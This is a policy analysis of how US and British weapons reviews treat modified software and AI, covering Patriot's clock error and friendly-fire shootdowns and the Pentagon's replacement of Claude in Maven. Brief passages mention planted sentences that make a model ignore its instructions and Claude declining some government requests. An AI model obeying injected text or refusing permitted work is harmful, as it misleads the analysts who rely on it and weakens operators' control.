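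The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, so a change of orders can matter as much as a change of code. The directive therefore makes regional commanders responsible too, barring them from using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without specific approval. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still sees a critical gap in the policy because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

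The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing section or the services' separate duty to arrange legal reviews. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, describing the weapon and giving the waiver's reason and expected duration.

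Outsiders know little about how officials apply these rules. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons go through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so it is hard to say whether officials have ever stopped a retrained model under the "substantially differ" test.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again. That update was due by September 3 and is now overdue. After issuing it, the Pentagon must review the directive every year to account for the rapid development of AI.

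A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a rapid rewrite could pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

In mid-August, the U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) still had the 2023 version on its official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*. As of December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline, no new version had appeared publicly. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 wording is the best guide to the rules.

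Annual revisions would make old approvals harder to interpret. If officials approved a weapon under the 2023 list of five differences, and a later edition dropped "expected adversarial countermeasures", someone would have to decide which list applied to an update for disguised tanks. Each weapon's records would need to include the policy edition as well as the software version.

### Faster reviews for counter-drone systems

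The Pentagon has already changed its procedures for counter-drone systems, which detect, jam or shoot down drones. A memorandum Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, requires officials to treat delays in approving these systems as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

In a weapons safety review, specialists look for hazards such as accidental injury or damage. Under the memorandum, once a system has passed this review in one configuration and for one use, the armed services may not repeat it "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews remain compulsory where existing rules require them, but lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary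 information.

Officials must also reuse other services' configuration approvals and accepted test results, which should speed up decisions for commanders facing the same threat, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. A time limit is useful for software that keeps changing, because somebody has to look at the system again when the approval expires, even if nobody has reported a modification.

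*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a version of the memorandum, dated November 5, that removes references to a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's unmanned systems programs. Components now send completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the counter-drone effort. The reported corrections change who handles the paperwork but not the rule on material changes.

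### The cost of waiting and the cost of an error

There is a good case for reviewing weapons quickly, because a base cannot use a jammer while it waits for permission to switch it on. If the Army and the Air Force separately review the same interceptor in the same configuration for the same job, the second review may add months of delay without producing new knowledge. McKee and Colclough also describe the Army's central legal office as a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front.

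As a hypothetical example, suppose a hostile drone gets through a base's defenses once every 50 weeks on average, and new software would stop half of these attacks. A ten-week delay for review would then allow an average of 0.1 additional successful attacks. Suppose also that one update in 20 has a serious flaw that would do as much harm as two successful attacks, and that the review would find it. On average, the review would then prevent as much harm as the delay allows.

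The harm from a ten-day review would equal about 0.014 attacks. If the review caught the same flaws, its benefit would be seven times that harm. On these numbers, the Pentagon is right to want faster reviews but would be wrong to skip them. The result depends on how often updates have serious flaws, which a service can learn only by examining the updates.

Reviewers might well find fewer flaws in ten days than in ten weeks. The lawyers have some protection because the 10-day period for legal reviews starts when they have the information they need. If the developers haven't yet compared the old and new versions, a lawyer can ask for the comparison before the period begins. But the memorandum also tells the services to record delays as a "risk of inaction", so a lawyer who asks for more tests may have to explain the request to impatient superiors.

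Deciding whether a change is "material" is harder still. Neither The St Kitts Nevis Observer nor ExecutiveGov names an official who makes that decision for safety reviews. The developers know the software best but want to see it in use, and the service that bought it wants protection from drones. Safety specialists are more independent, but they may never hear of an update that someone else has already called minor.

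The rule also applies only if there is both a material change and a new risk. For an AI system, people often can't know about the risk until they test the change. Suppose developers retrain a drone detector to recognize a small fixed-wing drone, and it now sometimes mistakes light aircraft for that drone. The change looked minor in the release notes. Only tests with light aircraft would reveal the new risk, and the developers might not run them if they expected no new risk.

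Officials are also more likely to err toward calling a change immaterial. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an approval authority does nothing for 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Published accounts of the memorandum mention no similar penalty for wrongly calling a change immaterial. It would be sensible to have whoever calls a change immaterial sign that decision too and attach the version comparison.

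Whether the ban on repeating a safety review covers a retrained detector also depends on what "configuration" means. If it includes the weights, the threshold and the data feeds, retraining changes the configuration and the ban doesn't apply. If it means only a product name and a list of hardware, developers could retrain the detector every week under one safety review.

### British reviews and changes in capability

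Britain's written condition for reviewing a changed weapon again is one sentence in *UK Weapon Reviews*, an official account published by the Ministry of Defence in 2016. It promises a further review "where there is any change in a systems' use or capability", so the change need not be substantial.

The British review also covers more kinds of equipment than the American one. The ministry requires legal review of equipment including sighting equipment, laser designators, data links and "software used for processing target data". Tank-finding software on an analyst's computer would therefore need a British review, even if it had no physical connection to a weapon. Using existing equipment in a novel way may also require a review.

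Version 2 can recognize tire-covered tanks that version 1 missed, so it probably has a new capability. A version that finds the same tanks but misidentifies different trucks is a harder case. Its makers could say its capability is unchanged, although it now puts different civilians in danger. The Army regulation's phrase "anticipated effects" covers that danger better, because the original reviewers did not anticipate it.

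Lawyers from the navy, army and air force carry out the British reviews at a ministry think tank that is independent of the three services' chains of command. They normally review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying particular equipment and when the finished equipment enters service. One lawyer drafts the review and sends it to the procurement team to check the technical facts. A second lawyer must then approve it.

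The lawyers' footnotes to their advice list the test results and other documents they relied on, which leaves a partial record of the system as reviewed. A later lawyer can see at once that version 2 came after the review if the footnotes identify the model version and the test images, but learns much less if they cite only the manufacturer's brochure.

For urgent battlefield needs, the lawyers can review a change orally and follow up with fuller written advice. That might suit an update that has to reach the front within hours. A lawyer could approve version 2 by phone for use by analysts who confirm every flag, then study the comparison properly the next day. But an oral review depends on the facts the caller provides, and a developer who hasn't run the comparison can't provide many.

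When the lawyers conclude that a piece of equipment doesn't need a review, they record the decision in a "non-review". They also consider whether the equipment affects a platform or related system enough to require a review of that instead. This procedure addresses the problem of who decides better than anything in the published accounts of the American counter-drone memorandum, because independent lawyers make the decision and somebody can check it later.

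The lawyers can only do this for changes they hear about. The last of the three regular reviews happens when equipment enters service, and a contractor could retrain a model several times after that. The 2016 account describes close contact between lawyers and procurement teams, but it gives no procedure for telling the lawyers each time somebody replaces the model's weights.

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, is more relevant once a weapon is in service, because it covers AI in use as well as in development. It is internal policy and does not replace the Article 36 review. The two could work well together if the teams that maintain a model passed their new test results to the lawyers. Otherwise, the old legal advice would stay in place, however well a team had documented the new version.

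### The rules applied to five changes

The table applies each rule to five changes to a weapon with a built-in tank recognizer. In the first four columns, the developers retrain the recognizer, an operator lowers its decision threshold, a new camera supplies its images, or another company's model replaces it. In the last column, an update lets the weapon attack by itself, where previously an operator had to select each target. For the senior review, the weapon in the first four columns is autonomous and officials have already approved it. The counter-drone row covers the same changes to a drone detector that controls a weapon.

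These answers follow the wording of the rules, and officials could reasonably disagree about several of them. The threshold change is the hardest to classify. If the designers built in a range of settings and the reviewers approved the whole range, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 is ordinary use of the weapon. But if the reviewers saw test results only at 0.9, lowering it has much the same effect as an update, and the operator can do it in seconds without telling anyone.

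| Rule | Retraining | Lower threshold | New data feed | Model replacement | Added autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2311.01: legal review of modified weapons | Yes, read literally | Unclear if the setting was already available | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |
| Army Regulation 27-53: new opinion after a substantial field change in use or effects | If errors change substantially | If errors change substantially | If errors change substantially | If errors change substantially | Very likely |
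| Directive 3000.09: tests after any change | Yes | Yes, unless earlier tests covered the setting | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps of the whole system |
| Directive 3000.09: senior policy review | Only if outside the approved scope | Probably not | Probably not, unless the mission or environment also changes | Only if outside the approved scope | Yes, unless exempt |
| Counter-drone memorandum: repeat safety review | If material and a new risk | If material and a new risk | If material and a new risk | Likely, as the configuration differs | Very likely |
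| British 2016 account: legal review after a change in use or capability | Yes, if it recognizes new targets | Arguable | Likely, if it changes what the weapon can detect | Likely, if performance differs | Yes |

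## Patriot in 1991 and 2003: an air defense system used outside its tested conditions

The US Army changed the software, targets and operating mode of the Patriot air defense system after it entered service, long before anyone retrained a target recognizer at the front. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. These cases involve conventional software, whose rules programmers write by hand, rather than machine learning. But investigators have explained them in unusual detail, including, in one case, how a computer stored the number 0.1.

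### From aircraft to Scuds

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the designers meant Patriot to protect Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2, or about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) dates the first upgrades against short-range ballistic missiles to 1988, four years after the Army fielded the system.

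In the Gulf War the Army sent Patriots to Saudi Arabia and Israel to stop Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about Mach 5. Nobody had used Patriot against Scuds before. The batteries now generally stayed in one place, so their crews could leave them running for days. The Patriot Project Office in Alabama modified the software six times during the conflict as it learned how Scuds flew. A crew had to shut its battery down for at least an hour or two to install each modification.

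To follow a Scud, Patriot's computer predicts the missile's next position from its velocity and the time of the last radar detection. The system then processes only the signals from the range gate, a window around that position. If an object appears in the window, the system confirms it as a Scud and can engage it. An error in the time shifts the window away from the missile, and the shift is larger for faster missiles.

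### A tenth of a second in 24 bits

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1, a number with no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits (0.000110011001100…) go on forever, but the computer's registers, the small stores it used for arithmetic, held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a 1992 article by a computer scientist, calculated that cutting off the digits after the 23rd binary place leaves

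0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰).

The Patriot's calculated time fell behind by one part in 1,048,576, or about one second for every 12 days of running. On February 25, 1991, Alpha Battery at Dhahran Air Base in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours. At 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error is 360,000 divided by 1,048,576, about 0.3433 seconds, which matches GAO's figure.

GAO puts the resulting shift in the range gate at 687 meters. But it also gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 meters per second), and a missile at that speed covers only about 575 meters in 0.3433 seconds. All of GAO's published distances fit a speed of 2,000 meters per second, so whoever calculated them probably assumed a faster Scud.

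| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (meters) | Shift at 2,000 m/s (meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 46 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 115 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 575 | 687 |

Project officials told GAO that Patriot loses a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50 percent, which takes about 20 hours. After 100 hours, Alpha Battery's range gate had shifted five times as far, so the battery could not track the incoming Scud and did not fire at it. The missile hit an Army barracks.

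The same flaw would have done little harm in the use the designers intended. After four hours of running, the time error is about 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at Mach 2 flies about 9 meters in that time. The Army used Patriot against faster targets and ran it for longer, and both changes increased the error in the target's calculated position.

### Two weeks of warning

The Army learned of the problem before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to do the same because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. On February 11 the project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but GAO found that Army officials never used the data to calculate this. They assumed that other crews did not run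 their systems for eight hours at a time.

The Army corrected the software and released the new version on February 16, 1991. Five days later it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. A crew that knew the limit could have turned the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, one day after the attack.

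Army officials blamed wartime transport for the delay in shipping the corrected software. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that the Army gave the correction low priority because specialists did not expect such long runs. The vague warning supports Ding's claim that specialists did not expect them, but GAO does not report that anyone held up the shipment for that reason.

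The soldiers might have died even if the range gate had worked. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, which people debated for years. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the Army's own studies and a critical analysis by two MIT scientists. The clock error explains why Alpha Battery did not fire, but nobody can know whether its interceptors would have hit the Scud.

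### A correction in only some of the code

A slow clock should not have mattered much in the first place. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since somebody switched it on. Call the true times of the pulses *t*₁ and *t*₂, and write ε for 2⁻²⁰. If the computer shortens both times in the same way, it gets

*t*₂(1 − ε) − *t*₁(1 − ε) = (*t*₂ − *t*₁)(1 − ε).

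For pulses one second apart, the result is wrong by about a millionth of a second, however long the battery has been running. A Scud moves less than 2 millimeters in a millionth of a second.

Skeel noticed this puzzle and made further inquiries. While adapting Patriot to ballistic missiles, he reports, programmers had added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore sometimes subtracted a shortened time from an accurate one:

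*t*₂ − *t*₁(1 − ε) = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + ε*t*₁.

The extra term, ε*t*₁, grows for as long as the battery runs. After 100 hours it is 0.3433 seconds.

The algebra is right, and it explains why an error in the total running time could spoil a calculation about two nearby pulses. The evidence for the partial correction is weaker. Skeel does not name his sources for it, and GAO, whose staff examined the tracking programs, does not mention it. The six wartime modifications make it plausible but do not confirm it.

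If Skeel's account is correct, the old code was safer than the half-corrected code. The program relied on its parts making the same error, and putting a more accurate routine in only some of them made their errors differ. The tank finder's model and decision threshold depend on each other in a similar way. If developers install a model that gives every vehicle a higher score but leave the threshold at 0.9, the program will flag more trucks, even if the new model is better at ranking tanks above trucks.

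A short regression test could easily have missed Patriot's problem, because after one hour of operation the range gate had moved only 6 or 7 meters. After the war the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long use.

### Automatic mode

Patriot crews could run the system in semi-automatic mode, in which it fired only if an operator authorized it, or in automatic mode, in which it fired unless an operator stopped it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where the radar picture was more cluttered and objects were easier to misidentify.

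When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Studies that Hawley worked on had found that the system's rules handled unusual or ambiguous situations too poorly for ordinary air defense. But a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to manage each step, so crews used automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. The Army was pleased with the results and continued to rely on automatic mode, while cutting operators' training and experience. Automatic mode had been in the system from the beginning, so a record of software versions alone would not show that the operators' role had changed.

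In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did well at its main job of intercepting ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, credited it with eight successful engagements and one probable success against the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board thought a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a "poor match" for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

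The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. At that volume, even one error per million observations could lead to deaths. By the rule of thumb for error-free trials, testers would need about three million independent observations without an error to support a claim that the rate is that low. They could hardly collect that many in live tests, so they would have to rely heavily on simulation.

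### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado bomber was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defense and killed both airmen on board.

The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado's descent fitted these criteria. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Patriot crew's training had the same weakness because it focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi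 weapons or false alarms.

Identification failed as well. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe device, which answers a coded radio query. The battery sent the encrypted query, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it relied on a neighboring battery's radio to contact headquarters. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely on its own, though people still decided whether to fire.

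US Central Command gave a simpler explanation. It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty device and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful to anyone who has to approve such a system, because some aircraft will always have broken equipment, and the classification criteria help determine whether an aircraft that sends no identification signal gets shot down.

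New conditions explain only part of this accident, because the Army had already seen some of the problems. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Ding cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the problem or cover it in training.

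### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted to check each target again before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. On April 2, Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the battalion's air defense ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

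On this account, the new precaution failed in much the same way as the partial correction Skeel described. Commanders changed the launchers' status but not the operating mode, so an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to fire.

Central Command described the launch as deliberate. Its investigators concluded that two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for a missile and that each one's report made the others more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command center then ordered two missiles launched. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, supports Hawley's version of the order. Riggs, a television reporter, had spent time with the battery before the shootdown but relied on unnamed sources for the event itself. His sources also told him that none of the battalion's data recorders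 were working, so investigators may never settle the question.

Riggs had seen false missile tracks on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion, and soldiers told him they had never encountered such tracks anywhere else. A battery in Jordan had the same problem, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Ding explains that the false tracks arose when several Patriot radars operating close together followed the same aircraft. Software that worked well at a test site with one radar could therefore perform badly in a crowded deployment.

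At another battery about 100 miles to the south, the symbol for White's lead aircraft changed to a missile symbol. According to Riggs, the officers there had more time, checked the flight data despite orders to launch, and held their fire.

The Army later modified the system to add oversight of launch decisions and taught crews to question its classifications. The Army also runs regression tests on Patriot software, including one that completed a user test in January 2013, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the test script.

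### What a legal review might have caught

The public investigations deal with engineering, training and command. Neither the GAO report nor the published summaries of the Defense Science Board and British inquiries mention a legal weapon review, although the board's full report is classified. American lawyers probably reviewed Patriot at some point, since the United States had set up its review mechanism ten years before the Army fielded the system. Any claim about whether they reviewed it again before the Army used it against Scuds would also be an inference.

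A second review might not have helped at Dhahran, because failing to stop a Scud breaks no rule of targeting law, and a lawyer could have approved Patriot's use against ballistic missiles without asking about its clock. The 2003 shootdowns were not attacks on civilians, but a reviewer would be concerned that criteria broad enough to match a bomber sending no identification signal might also match a civilian aircraft with a broken transponder. Ding recounts that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a warship with a highly automated air defense system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board.

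A reviewer could have helped most by approving Patriot with conditions, such as a maximum running time or a ban on automatic mode in crowded airspace. The Army's original guidance against automatic mode was a limit of this kind, though Hawley does not say it came from lawyers. Under Britain's 2016 policy, abandoning that guidance would call for a new review because it changed how the Army used the system. The American rule on modified weapons is harder to apply, since a crew could switch Patriot to automatic mode without modifying anything.

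## Language models replaced inside military systems, and who may change them

Patriot crews knew when their software changed because they had to shut the battery down for an hour or two to install the new version. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, can be much easier to replace. If a military platform uses one, an administrator may only have to edit a line in a settings file. Analysts would see the same screen when they logged in the next morning, so they might not know the model had changed.

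In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir that combines intelligence data and helps plan strikes. The replacement followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who may limit or change a model that soldiers depend on.

### What happens when an analyst asks a question

A platform usually connects to an LLM through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which programs exchange messages. Suppose an analyst asks which buildings in a town an enemy signals unit is using. The platform searches its databases for relevant reports, combines them with the question and standing instructions such as "give the date of every report", and sends everything to the model as one message. A filter may check the message before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the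 analyst, who sees only the answer.

Somebody can exchange any part of this chain:

- The model. The message names the model that should answer it. If the name is an alias such as "latest", the supplier can point it to a new version without anyone editing the platform.
- The instructions. If an administrator deletes the line about dates, the analyst may no longer notice that a report is eight years old.
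- The filters, often called classifiers, which score text and block some of it. A stricter one can turn an answer into a refusal.
- The document sources. If the platform loses access to a database of schools and hospitals, the same model will give a different answer about the same building.

Changing the instructions alone can have large effects. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the code and instructions around the model, and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

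The number of configurations also grows quickly. A platform with four models, three sets of instructions and two filter settings has 24. Testers who wanted 300 error-free trials of each, enough to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent, would need 7,200 trials, plus 1,800 for each additional model.

### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon accessed the models through other companies' platforms. The terms allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

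That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

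On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He signed the formal decision on March 3. On March 4 one of his under secretaries was still sending Amodei contract language, commenting, "I think we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have meant by September 1.

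OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes its terms. One of OpenAI's limits was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which sounds much like Anthropic's. OpenAI planned to enforce its limits partly by running its models only in cloud data centers, not on "edge devices" such as drones. It would also run and update its own classifiers.

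The argument for cloud-only deployment is that it keeps a model out of weapons that make split-second decisions, since these can lose their connection and so need a model on board. Critics answered that a drone can use a small onboard image model to recognize the target while a larger model in the cloud handles most of the steps leading to the attack. A source quoted by The Verge also doubted that a classifier could determine whether a person had reviewed an attack, and said OpenAI's classifiers could not block a use that the government considered lawful. The doubt about human review seems right, since a classifier processes only text and cannot confirm what an officer did.

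### What replaced Claude, and when

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on October 11 that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact, as Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can download and run themselves. People who build applications on the platform choose which model to use. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that OpenAI replaced Anthropic, but gave no source.

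Sankar's list is probably the better guide, because Palantir runs the platform. Claude was in service on classified networks in early March, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, so the change came within the following seven months. Nobody has published the date, the versions or which model took over which task. If users choose their own models, there may be no single date.

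Sankar's claim of no operational impact is also hard to check. Palantir sells the ability to switch between models, and he published no comparison of the old model with the new one. Users would notice a crash, but they could miss a slight drop in the accuracy of intelligence summaries for months.

The analysts may have little time to notice. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming ten eight-hour working days, that cuts the work per strike from about four hours to about 14 seconds. A person with 14 seconds per strike has to trust most of the software's output without checking it, even if, as Sankar insists, AI does not pick the targets.

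Even a model's maker may not know whether the military used it in a particular strike. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed in a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and reported that some military staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputes that account and thinks human error is more likely. Amodei, whose company makes Claude, said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude for the strike. The system has since changed again. According to Clubic, Palantir says it has added AI agents to check a step in the process that Palantir does not manage.

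### Two courts on who could change the model

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Most of the government's reasons came from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data.

Anthropic described the technology quite differently, and the government did not rebut that description in the California case. Claude Gov's weights stay fixed once the Pentagon has the model. Anthropic cannot access it, shut it down or read users' questions. To change the model, the company has to train a new one and offer it as a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model on prompts that imitate real work, and compare the results with those of earlier models and with human answers. Claude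 Gov's monitoring software can record risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

If this is accurate, Anthropic had less technical control over Claude Gov than OpenAI planned to keep over its own models. Anthropic's two limits existed only in writing, while OpenAI would have classifiers running between the user and the model and would update them itself.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the first law covered sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement about a contract. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

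The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law on September 25, by two votes to one. That law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this does not require malice. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates. The judges also considered that Claude had declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and that the Pentagon feared a refusal during combat could cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)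 reports that the dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

The two accounts of updates are compatible. Anthropic can build a new model with different behavior, but the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The risk then depends on how well the Pentagon's tests detect the changed behavior.

The first designation remains blocked, and the second remains in force. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. No decision had been reported by December 5.

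### The clause on vendor changes

Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, which also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

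The memorandum also pushes agencies to change models more often. The White House gave them 120 days, until October 3, to update their purchasing procedures for "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". If four suppliers each released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have 16 to consider a year. A ten-day legal review of each would take 160 days of a lawyer's time.

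There is a strong case for the clause, because a commander cannot plan an operation around software that its supplier may switch off halfway through. Other governments have the same worry about American suppliers. Ukraine reported that terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its interceptor drones, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Officials and Musk disagree about what happened. NATO also uses Maven, and a Palantir executive has assured customers that neither the company nor the US government can turn it off remotely.

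Buying from several suppliers also helps. If one model fails or its maker withdraws it, the Pentagon can use another.

The companies argue that they know their models best. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier may also need to fix a flaw quickly. For example, an enemy might learn to plant sentences in documents that make a model ignore its instructions. The supplier could block them with a new filter within hours if it doesn't have to wait for an official to approve the change.

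But a supplier that can tighten a filter can also degrade the system. The new filter might block an analyst who quotes the planted sentence to ask about it. The government therefore has good reason to want to know about every filter update, including helpful ones. It could approve some kinds of urgent update in advance, as long as the supplier reports each one and the Pentagon can reverse it.

The memorandum doesn't define "materially modify" or name the official who must give approval. The clause restricts companies and adversaries, so it doesn't cover a government employee who picks another model from a menu. Replacing Claude with a different company's model is about as large a change as anyone can make to an LLM application, but because the government ordered the replacement, it automatically met the condition of knowledge and approval.

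A government official may approve an update after checking its security, its price or whether it works with the existing software, without a legal review. The memorandum separately requires testing and compliance with the law, but it does not require a lawyer to review how a new model affects the choice of targets. Maven is a decision-support system, so Britain's policy would be more likely than the American rules to require such a review.

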